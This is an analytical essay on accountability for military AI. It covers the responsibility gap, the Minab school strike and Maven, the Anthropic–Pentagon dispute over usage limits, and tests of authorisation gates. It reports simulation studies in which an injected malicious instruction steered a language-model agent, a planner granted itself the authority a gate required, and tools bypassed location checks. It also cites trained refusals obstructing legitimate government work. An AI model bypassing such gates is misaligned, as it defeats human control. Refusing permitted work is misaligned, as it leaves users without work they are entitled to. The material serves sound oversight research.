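One reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that deploying the weapon is a responsible act. A commander who switches on a battery knowing its error rate has chosen to impose that risk, much as one who fires artillery accepts that some shells will miss. This is persuasive when one well-informed person makes the decision, but less so when it is divided among many people. Suppose the error rate is one in 500 and about three light aircraft a day pass within range. If nothing else prevents a mistaken shot, the chance of at least one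 is about 0.6% in a day and about 86% over a year, in which about 1,000 aircraft pass. Each day's commander accepts a small risk that may well be reasonable, but the air force that keeps the battery running all year can expect to shoot down an innocent aircraft. A criminal court looking for a person who made a culpable choice may not find one.

A force can also assign duties in advance, as Australia does with its Accountable Officers. At the airbase, a written order could make one named officer responsible for entering flight notices. An officer who neglected the task could be punished under US military law for dereliction of duty, without proof that they meant to harm anyone. The penalty would be for neglecting a task, not for killing four people, so it may seem far too light to the victims' families. Assigned duties can also put blame on someone with no real authority. An officer who has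 to check 300 notices a night alone is easy to blame, although the fault lies with whoever set the staffing. A duty is fair only if its holder has the time, information and power to carry it out, which is close to the tracing condition for meaningful human control.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued in 2016 that autonomous weapons could commit serious violations of humanitarian law without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. Crootof proposed a different remedy, in which states would be strictly liable for such violations under a law of "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can order compensation, and strict liability means the claimant does not have to prove fault. The families in the helicopter case would have to show that the battery unlawfully destroyed the aircraft, but not whose carelessness led to it.

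Strict liability would also give states a reason to make weapons safer, if the payments were large enough. A weapon that mistakenly shot down two aircraft a year, each with four people aboard, would kill eight people a year. If the state owed $1 million per death, a $2 million second sensor that halved the errors would save it $4 million a year. At $10,000 per death, the same sensor would save only $40,000 a year. Nobody would be punished under war torts, and a rich state might treat the payments as a routine cost. The proposal also needs a court or claims body that states have agreed to obey, and few states at war are likely to agree to one.

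Each of the three replies covers a different part of the responsibility gap, and none closes it alone. Criminal law can deal with people who knew about a serious danger and ignored it, assigned duties can make people answerable for neglect, and state liability can compensate for the errors that remain. Together they leave Sparrow's argument weak against a defensive battery with tested error rates, though it is still strong against a weapon whose behaviour its users cannot predict.

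### The records an investigator needs

All of these routes depend on evidence that is easily lost. If the battery overwrites its camera footage every morning, nobody can later establish whether the operator could have seen the red crosses. The table lists a minimum set of records for the invented helicopter case and who would probably hold each one.

| Record | What it helps to establish | Likely holder |
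|---|---|---|
| Model version, test results and training history | Whether the crew used the version that officials approved, and which faults testers knew about | Supplier and programme office |
| Raw radar and camera data | What the software and crew could have detected | Battery |
| Limits, maps and flight notices in force | What the commander had permitted, and what the base already knew | Base headquarters |
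| Settings, including any age limit on data | Whether someone had switched off a warning | Battery and supplier |
| Approvals, with a copy of the screen at that moment | What each person knew when deciding | Battery and base headquarters |
| Vetoes, overrides and changes to the gate | Whether anyone tried to stop the shot or had weakened a check | Battery |

Investigators can replay the engagement if they have the raw data and the exact model version used, since engineers may have retrained the classifier afterwards. They would first confirm that the software again labels the helicopter a drone with about 97% confidence. They could then change one input at a time, such as the measured speed or the strength of the radar return, to learn what caused the mistake. They could not do this if the battery had stored only the final label.

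Assaad and Dorsey would require auditability from the design stage, which makes sense because nobody can recover data that a system never recorded. The Cove proposes a review record for each AI-derived strike, listing the model, its confidence, evidence of verification and any doubts about the training data. Operators would flag a recommendation if the data came from an unknown source or an ally, or if the model had recently been updated. The flag would change what the unit had to document but would not stop the strike. For an ally's system, the unit would also need a prior agreement on access, since the ally may hold the model and refuse to share it.

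The harder problem is that the force under investigation usually controls most of the evidence. Bo suggests that tamper-evident logs, including ones based on blockchains, could help. A simple version computes a short digital fingerprint of each night's log and deposits it with an inspector outside the chain of command. If anyone later alters the log, its fingerprint will no longer match the deposited one. This reveals changes made after the deposit, but not false entries made before it or a camera that someone had switched off. The inspector should therefore receive copies of the data too. AULA's record of who approved each mission plan would need the same protection.

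Military records can also be wrong. Just Security's *In the U.S. Strike on an Iranian School* draws on a study of more than 200 US military investigations into civilian harm. The study found that investigators relied mainly on internal records, rarely visited strike sites and seldom interviewed survivors. In the helicopter case, the most important document could be the relief organisation's copy of its flight notice, which would not be in any military database.

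### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US–Israeli war against Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media put the death toll at 168. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, but walls had separated it from the base for almost a decade. Satellite images showed a football pitch and play markings there.

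A preliminary Pentagon inquiry into the deadly strike on a school in Iran found in March that US Central Command had made a targeting mistake using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to New York Times reporting relayed by The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school*. Unnamed officials involved in the later, fuller investigation told the Los Angeles Times that an analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. They said the order to hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours left less time for checks. They also said Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no member of such a team reviewed the site. The officials did not know whether that review would have caught the error.

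The evidence on AI is narrower. Central Command used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data inputs and helps staff prepare targets. The officials said the school, still classified as a Revolutionary Guard site, went into Maven with other potential targets and was among those recommended for the first day. They also said some staff relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated information, though it is unclear why. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

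These accounts show that people involved in the investigation regard over-reliance on AI as one contributing factor. They do not show that software decided to attack, or that an AI model first identified the school as a military site, a classification made years earlier. In March, Bo, relying on New York Times reporting, thought it unlikely that Claude, the Anthropic model used with Maven, was the primary cause. Both assessments could be right, since staff can rely too much on a tool that did not cause the original error.

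Bo adds that platforms of this kind can flag old data and prompt further checks. Bo argues that if Central Command had such a function and failed to set it up properly, that failure would itself breach the duty to take precautions. Maven's settings on the day would help to establish whether this happened. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines intelligence for inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work. This shows that the company thought such a check was useful, but does not show that the lack of one caused the deaths.

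Minab differs from the cases Matthias and Sparrow had in mind because nothing published suggests that an autonomous weapon selected the school. Responsibility is hard to assign because many people each made part of the mistake. A UN fact-finding mission nevertheless found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports the mission's view that US forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) notes that the finding is not binding but could support later court cases. Neither Iran nor the United States has joined the Rome Statute, so the International Criminal Court would normally need Iran's consent or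 a referral from the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto.

Public accounts differ even on the timing of the missiles. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes three missiles in rapid succession, while The Week reports two strikes 40 minutes apart. Forty minutes might have given someone time to look at the damage and reconsider, so launch and communication logs could affect whether anyone is judged reckless.

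On 13 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a command investigation led by a general from outside Central Command, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. Such an investigation is administrative and can recommend discipline or compensation, but Just Security explains that any sign of a crime should go to military criminal investigators. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the military had delayed a separate intelligence review.

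The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times said in September that the main investigation had been nearly complete for months. In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that they planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon had not released it by early December.

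The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. A Pentagon official said in October that the investigation was still under way, so the 30-day period might not begin until the department declared the work finished. Congress had not yet passed the bill when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) appeared on 17 November.

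## What limits AI suppliers may set on military use

Palantir and Anthropic supplied software for Maven, but neither had authority over the strike on Minab. A supplier can still affect what a force can do, because it sets terms of use, trains the model, issues new versions and often knows more about the software than the buyer.

### Influence without command

In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Peng Wei and Wesley Shu describe five ways a supplier can shape military decisions. The most direct is to restrict what the model may do, either in the contract or in the model's training. Suppose the company that supplied the illustrative battery's classifier trained it months earlier to give no label to objects flying over houses, perhaps without telling anyone at the base. The authorisation gate blocks a launch against any unlabelled object, so the company's choice would prevent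 the shot even if the base commander had judged such shots acceptable.

An update can have a similar effect. Suppose the old version scored 900 of every 1,000 attacking drones above the gate's 95% threshold, and the new version scores only 800 above it. Under the same orders, the battery then holds fire on 200 attackers instead of 100.

A supplier also gains leverage once a unit depends on its product, because it could suspend the service or raise the price. If only the supplier can see why the model gave no answer, the crew cannot tell a deliberate restriction from a fault. Finally, staff may get used to a model's limits and stop asking for anything beyond them. All of this gives the supplier some authority that it does not formally have, even if it has no bad intentions.

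### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The fullest public record of a dispute over a supplier's limits on military use is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon adopted Claude Gov, a version for national security users, in March 2025. The terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

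That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but wanted to keep the two prohibitions. The word "lawful" did not rule out either prohibited use. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, so "all lawful uses" would include them.

Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI allows practices that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic is well placed to know how reliably Claude behaves, and the Pentagon can test this for itself. But the surveillance argument is partly about what the law should allow, and a supplier has no special standing on that question.

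On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, called the concerns "understandable", and gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk if it refused, or possibly to invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is essential. Amodei refused. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

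On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Formal designations under two laws followed on 3 March.

The Pentagon's main justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access a model after delivery. The delivered copy does not change, Anthropic cannot see what users type, and any new version is a separate model that the Pentagon and its contractors test before use. The government later argued instead that Anthropic might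 tamper with a future version before delivery. Such tampering is possible, but the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model.

Michael also objected that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. By his account, its leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Even so, the Pentagon had good reason to reject an arrangement like the one Michael described, because an operator at the illustrative battery, with 60 seconds to decide, could not wait for a company's approval.

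### Two courts, two laws

Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law at issue defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage, maliciously alter or otherwise subvert a system. Lin held that this definition is aimed at covert acts and does not cover a company that openly insists on contract terms. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The evidence included an email that Michael sent Amodei the day after the designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

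On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law behind this designation covers "any person" who may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that training Claude to refuse tasks is manipulation, whatever the motive. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Katsas saw no reason to doubt that Anthropic had "noble intentions".

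The courts also focused on different ways of enforcing a limit. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on the Pentagon. The D.C. Circuit concentrated on restrictions Anthropic could build in before delivery. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the court's concern that a critical defence system might "fail to engage", and reports that built-in restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. In California, the government's example was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version and worked with Anthropic to fix the problem. The incident shows that trained refusals can obstruct legitimate government work, but it is weak evidence about how a version built for the military would behave.

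The two readings of the law can coexist because the wording differs. The findings on motive are harder to reconcile. Lin concluded that the government was retaliating against Anthropic's speech, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing a contract term. The rulings do not formally contradict each other because they concern different official actions.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington, warning that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. According to National Law Review, the majority's reading could also cover any software company able to cut off a customer who does not pay. This is a serious weakness because every company that trains a model influences what that model will and won't do, so a test that ignores motive does little to separate dangerous suppliers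 from ordinary ones.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for that prediction. Unless the full court intervenes, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, although Anthropic has won its challenge to the wider bans.

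### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 requires an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services, so Anthropic's competitors face the same demand. At the February meeting, Hegseth said the Pentagon's many other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon around the time the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei wrote in a leaked memo that the deal included a "safety layer", which he dismissed as "safety theater". He was writing about a rival that had just won the business, so the remark is poor evidence of how well the layer works. The ruling does not set out OpenAI's terms.

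A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" can still have as much influence as one that restricts use. A contract can prohibit a use that the supplier cannot detect or stop, as with Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon. Another contract might allow every lawful use of a product that includes software to block some requests. The second supplier would have more real authority over an operation, despite having less formal say. On the D.C. Circuit's reading, such software could also count as manipulation, although a buyer who had agreed to it would have little reason to complain.

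### The White House rules on suppliers

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum that also ordered an update to US weapons policy, requires national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company is able to disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that US forces depend on. The agencies must also ensure that no company is able to materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

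The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires them. The White House gave agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they can quickly adopt leading models from several suppliers.

The rule against interference is reasonable for a weapon in use, since a crew under attack cannot negotiate with a supplier. But the rule also covers a company's ability to interfere, even if the company never uses it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can nearly always disconnect a customer, so the rule favours models that run on the government's machines.

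It is less clear whether the rule prohibits refusals that a supplier openly trains into a model. In the memorandum, the phrase about government approval seems to apply only to modifications, but the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) also applies approval to disabling and degrading. On the *Fact Sheet*'s reading, the government could knowingly buy a model with agreed limits. The published memorandum also calls for testing but does not require suppliers to disclose weaknesses they know about. Requiring disclosure would help the buyer more than a supplier's promise to allow every use.

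### Decision sovereignty

Wei and Shu approach the problem through design, defining decision sovereignty as a state's ability to keep control of six elements of an AI-supported decision. The examples in the table are invented.

| Element | What the state controls | How the illustrative battery could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which outputs may inform which actions | The supplier's terms prohibit using its threat ranking to choose targets |
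| Routing | Which model or reviewer handles a task, and what happens if one fails | The radar can send tracks only to one company's model |
| Version | When to replace, freeze or restore a model | The supplier changes the classifier without the unit's approval |
| Constraint | Refusals, limits on use and thresholds for asking a person | The classifier withholds labels under a rule the commander did not set |
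| Audit | Logs, sources of data and records for review | Only the supplier can find out why a label is missing |
| Action | Final approval, above all for lethal force | A label triggers a launch without passing through the gate |

Their design has six layers. The first records the source and uncertainty of incoming data. In the second, one or more commercial or government models analyse the data. The third is state-controlled software that puts the models' results into a common format, chooses which model handles each task, and switches to another if one is unavailable. The fourth applies the state's own rules and sends some cases to human reviewers. The fifth, an authorisation layer, stops consequential actions from going ahead on a model's output alone. The sixth keeps records and allows a quick return to an earlier version.

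The paper contrasts this with "model-centric integration", in which a force connects its work directly to a supplier's model, which both analyses the data and enforces the limits. The supplier decides when to update the model unless the contract provides otherwise, and investigators depend partly on what the supplier discloses. If the supplier withdraws, the force may lose much of its capability. Under the layered design, the force could replace the model and keep its rules, logs and approvals. Allies could also use different models under compatible rules.

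The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. It also omits its internal methods because they are trade secrets, so the advantages it lists are predictions that outsiders cannot yet test on the actual system.

Replacing a model also takes time, even when the software makes it easy to substitute another. The illustrative battery's reviewers need about 1,500 test runs for a new classifier, which would take about 75 days at 20 runs a day. A base that suddenly lost its only classifier would have no approved replacement during that time. To avoid the gap, it needs a second classifier that has already passed the tests, or the right to keep running the old one. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, which also suggests that replacement is slow.

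The design does not fit every weapon. Wei and Shu would not let a model's output directly trigger lethal action. The battery fires under permission that its commander gave hours earlier, so it complies only if that permission counts as the required approval. If the state controls every constraint, a supplier can no longer stop a reckless use by refusing, and the state's own lawyers, commanders and courts would have to stop it.

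### What design can settle and what needs law

The government's strongest argument is about democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can withhold money, but neither the public nor a commander can remove a supplier's chief executive. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*, acting attorney general Todd Blanche argued that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". If each supplier set its own limits on force, the rules of war would vary with the software each unit bought. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds that forces face operational uncertainty when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

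Suppliers also have a good case for setting limits. They have seen their models fail in ways a buyer may not think to test, and a company should be free not to sell its product for a use it considers unsafe. Anthropic's lawyer argued in May that a government dissatisfied with Claude could simply not buy it (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). This answers the democratic argument fairly well, because a supplier that declines a sale does not decide what the military may do with other products. It is less convincing if only one company makes a model good enough for the task, or if the military already depends on that model.

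A government is free to choose when a supplier states its limits before the sale. But a supplier that can impose new limits during an operation has power over people who may have no alternative. A force can largely remove that power by running a fixed copy of the model on its own computers, testing it for refusals, logging any that occur in use, and keeping a second model ready. These measures would answer most of Michael's original worry about interference during an operation. They would be less effective against hidden tampering, because tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions.

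Software design cannot determine whether a company must sell its model for a use it considers unsafe, or how severely a government may punish it for refusing. Designing a system so that its model can be replaced does not help if every capable supplier refuses. The government would then have to build its own model, do without one, or try to compel a company to supply one. Courts would have to decide whether such compulsion was lawful.

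Design choices also cannot determine which uses should be lawful. If Congress prohibited the kinds of surveillance that worry Anthropic, a contract for "all lawful uses" would exclude them. Elected lawmakers would then have set the limit, and it would still apply if the Pentagon changed suppliers.

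## How governance-first and AI-centred designs compare in results

A limit on an autonomous weapon may prevent wrongful attacks, but it may also slow the weapon down or let an attacker through. Tests could measure these effects, but most published evidence compares a machine with people, or a new tool with an old procedure. Such comparisons show how capable the machine is, but not who should have authority over it.

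### What a fair test would measure

Six measures cover most of what a commander, a lawyer or an investigator would want to know about the illustrative battery:

- speed, meaning the time from detection to a decision the crew can act on, including any checking
- mission success, meaning the share of raids in which no drone comes within 2 km of the base
- wrongful engagements, such as shots at light aircraft or at drones over the village
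- missed threats, meaning hostile drones that the battery could have hit but did not
- behaviour when a link or sensor fails
- traceability, meaning the share of shots for which an investigator can establish who authorised them and what that person knew

A test that reports only one measure can make either design look good. A battery would record no wrongful engagements if it never fired, and no ignored threats if it fired at everything within reach. Reported mission success also depends on whether the testers count missions that achieved their aim but broke the rules.

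A fair comparison keeps the AI model, sensors, interceptors and raids the same and changes only who or what holds authority. Engineers could record several thousand tracks at the airbase and replay them through two versions of the system that use the same classifier. One version would have the authorisation gate and an operator's veto, and the other would have only a stop button. Two crews of similar experience would swap versions halfway through, so that neither design had the better crew and nobody saw the same track twice.

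The test would have to be large because wrongful engagements should be rare. Suppose one design wrongly fires on 1% of tracks and the other on 0.5%. At the usual 5% significance level, testers would need about 4,700 tracks per design to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

No published trial of a weapon appears to meet this standard, although armed forces may have run one in secret. The closest public evidence comes from exercises with AI-written battle plans, simulations of software gates, war games between language models, and the war in Ukraine.

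### The DASH trials

In 2025 the US Air Force began a series of two-week experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Companies build planning tools, and battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during combat, try them in a simulated battle.

In the first experiment, in April 2025, American and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario unaided and then a similar one with the new tools. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that average decision time fell sevenfold with the tools. The software also produced three times as many valid solutions, with an error rate about the same as people's. But everyone used the tools second, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Giving half the teams the tools first would have separated the two effects.

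The second experiment, in August 2025, tested how well tools could match weapons to targets. Henley (2025), in *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, reports that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that the software was about as accurate as people. A general on the project gave a more cautious account in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Staff wrote three attack plans in about 16 minutes and AI tools wrote ten in about eight seconds, but some of the AI plans would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as overlooking which sensor suits the weather. Both accounts can be true if the human plans had about as many faults.

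By the general's figures, the AI is about 400 times as fast per plan, but those figures cover only the writing. If an officer also needs two minutes to check each plan, whoever wrote it, the ten AI plans take just over 20 minutes in total, or about two minutes each, and the three human plans take 22 minutes, or a little over seven minutes each. The AI is then less than four times as fast. Subtle errors also take more time and expertise to find than obvious ones, so the gap would narrow further if AI plans contain more of them.

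The third experiment took place in September 2025. According to an official account, DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, the AI tools wrote plans in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. Of the best tool's plans, 97% were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people wrote.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put participants under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a drifting navy ship. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. The experiment also used unclassified stand-ins for the data and networks that battle managers know. Both people and software received about 20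 pages of briefing material, but the developers of the best tool had reformatted all its data and translated the written parts for it. The tool's time does not seem to include that preparation.

Comparing the best of six tools with typical human performance also favours the machines. If each tool's true rate of valid plans were 90% and judges assessed 30 plans from each, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one tool would score 97% (29 out of 30) or higher. The official account gives percentages but not the number of plans assessed, so readers cannot tell how much luck contributed. Luck is still unlikely to explain the whole gap between 48% and 97%, so the experiment is fair evidence that well-prepared software can outperform people on unfamiliar planning problems under time pressure.

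DASH provides much less evidence about giving AI authority, because the tools had none and people made the final decisions throughout. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing a plan it can carry out. DASH therefore supports using AI to propose plans, which both governance-first and AI-centred designs allow.

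A follow-up in May 2026 linked tools from different companies to identify potential targets, match forces to them and write the plans. One captain's team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single tasking and could complete five or six with the tool, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). This is one participant's experience, as the analysis was still under way. A researcher on the project predicted in Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools* that people and machines together will outperform either alone. The headline figures from the third experiment do not test this prediction, because they compare machine plans with human plans and include no score for plans that people had corrected.

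### Simulations of authorisation gates

The published study that comes closest to a fair test involves an evacuation planner rather than a weapon. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) simulated software that arranges the evacuation of wounded soldiers and forwards their medical records. The planner optimised for speed without access to the rules on who may receive a record. The researchers ran 400 episodes with and without a gate, which they call a shield, and changed nothing else.

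Without the gate, the planner delivered the record in every episode but broke a rule in 77% of them. With the gate, it broke no rules and delivered the record in 85% of episodes. The gate therefore lowered the success rate from 100% to 85% if every delivery counts as a success, but raised it from 23% to 85% if only lawful deliveries count.

In the 60 failed episodes, the planner could not reach any facility that the rules allowed. The gate applied those rules correctly, but the rules might have been too strict. A hospital without a patient's record may give worse care, and the simulation does not measure that harm.

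The gate refused at least one action in 308 episodes. In 248 of those, the planner still made a lawful delivery, typically after two extra software calls and one more round of planning. The illustrative battery would recover from refusals less often, because a drone 30 seconds from a barracks leaves little time to find an alternative.

Kekatos and colleagues deliberately gave the planner no knowledge of the rules and chose how often the fastest facility would be off limits, so the 77% figure does not predict how often real systems would break rules. A planner that knew the rules would presumably break fewer of them, and the gate would then make less difference.

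The team also tested the gate on Llama 3.2, a small language model, with 12 episodes in each condition. When the researchers inserted a malicious instruction, the model reached the forbidden outcome in six episodes without the gate and in none with it. In ordinary episodes, it did so once without the gate and never with it. The gate refused an average of 4.6 calls per ordinary episode, compared with 2.4 per attacked episode, which means it often interrupted harmless work. Zero failures in 12 episodes is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 24%.

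How a gate works matters as much as whether there is one. A simpler gate that checked each request with no memory of earlier ones missed six of nine designed attacks and refused a third of the lawful sequences. The full gate, which checked location, timing and content together, made neither kind of mistake, either in those tests or in 400 randomised sequences for each of two missions. But the researchers wrote both the attacks and the rules, and they acknowledge that such a test favours the gate.

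The team's most useful findings came from looking for faults in the gate. The planner could grant itself the authority the gate required, because nobody had restricted who could issue it. Three software tools could bypass the location check when placing records. The gate also refused all 33 lawful requests to open a data feed, because two parts of the software looked up the same authority in different ways. At the battery, similar faults might let the AI model sign its own launch order, fire through a maintenance channel, or hold fire after the base commander had validly renewed the order. The team fixed the faults it found but could not say that it had found them all.

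In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested a gate designed to stop unauthorised actions by a simulated robot arm with a mobile base. They ran 1,000 trials and compared the gate with five alternatives. With no gate, the robot carried out every unauthorised action. Fixed rules stopped 59.5% of them, and the full gate stopped 96.2%. Two simpler gates modelled on earlier research also stopped 96.2%, so the full system's extra components did not increase the share stopped before the robot moved.

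The full system kept monitoring after it approved an action and detected 61.3% of the violations that began after approval, such as a person walking into the robot's workspace. Safety checks built into each of the robot's skills detected 35.1%, and the two simpler gates detected none. This supports monitoring an interceptor after launch as well as checking the launch itself.

However, the 61.3% figure largely results from the researchers' own settings. They set the monitor's chance of noticing a problem in each environment, and those settings alone predicted a rate of about 60%. The monitor detected only 24.8% of incidents in which a person came too close, because most of the settings switched that check off.

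The gate refused none of the 493 legitimate actions in the trials. However, permitted and forbidden actions were easy to tell apart in the simulation, and Qin and colleagues expect false refusals where the distinction is less clear. They also simulated human approval with a random signal. In a separate set of runs, removing the approval step cut interception from 97.2% to 79.3%. This shows that the gate blocks actions until they are approved, but it doesn't show that a person would judge them well.

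Both studies found that the software checks take very little time. Kekatos and colleagues measured about five microseconds for each event, and Qin and colleagues measured less than one before each action. A drone flying at 50 metres per second covers a quarter of a millimetre in five microseconds, but 750 metres in the 15 seconds an operator needs to judge it. Computing time is therefore a poor argument against a gate. The main drawbacks are the time spent waiting for people and the useful actions the gate blocks.

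### Varying how much authority AI receives

A gate with fixed limits treats a system the same way on its first night as after a year of good results. A force might prefer to extend the system's authority as evidence of its reliability grows. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, treats this as a problem in Bayesian statistics, in which a decision-maker updates probabilities as evidence arrives. The organisation carries out a blend of two recommendations:

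action = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

The reference recommendation comes from a process the organisation has already validated, and α, between 0 and 1, is the AI's share of authority. Suppose the battery's software recommends keeping ten interceptors in reserve, and the reference plan recommends six. If α is 0.25, the battery keeps seven.

Dixon's policy adjusts α using the AI's past reliability, the current uncertainty and the possible consequences. It does not treat the AI's stated confidence as proof of reliability. Dixon compared it with five simpler policies, including a fixed α and a confidence threshold. The adaptive policy scored highest when the AI's quality was fragile, improving or high. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that moved decisions straight back towards the reference did better.

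Unlike DASH, this comparison gave every policy the same information and changed only the allocation of authority. But Dixon used synthetic data and past financial markets, not military decisions. The adaptive policy also had an advantage because it was designed to optimise the score used in the comparison.

A decision to fire cannot be blended in this way, because an interceptor is either launched or not. The battery's equivalent would be to vary its delegation limits, perhaps by letting it fire without approval only over the northern fields until it had a good record there. As with AULA's learning component, the software could tighten these limits itself, but only a person could loosen them.

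Withdrawing authority suddenly can also cause harm. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulates a planning cell in which a person and an AI system assess proportionality together. The AI's authority rises cautiously for the first 30 minutes. In a volatile setting with many civilians, trust then collapses and the AI abruptly loses its authority. The simulated military advantage drops below zero, while civilian harm remains high. The drop partly reflects the model's assumption that military advantage depends on the AI's authority. Still, a crew that has relied on software all night would probably struggle to take over during a raid, so it should practise doing so.

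Burak Oktenli, who has argued for enforcing authority outside the AI model, has designed experiments on this problem. Oktenli's *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed*, a self-published project page, describes a wheeled robot costing less than $500 that gains or loses autonomy according to a trust score, which measures how reliable its sensors are. The robot's four levels range from full autonomy to a safe mode with its motors off. It moves down when the score falls below 0.6 and up only when the score exceeds 0.8. This gap keeps the robot from switching back and forth when the score hovers around 0.7.

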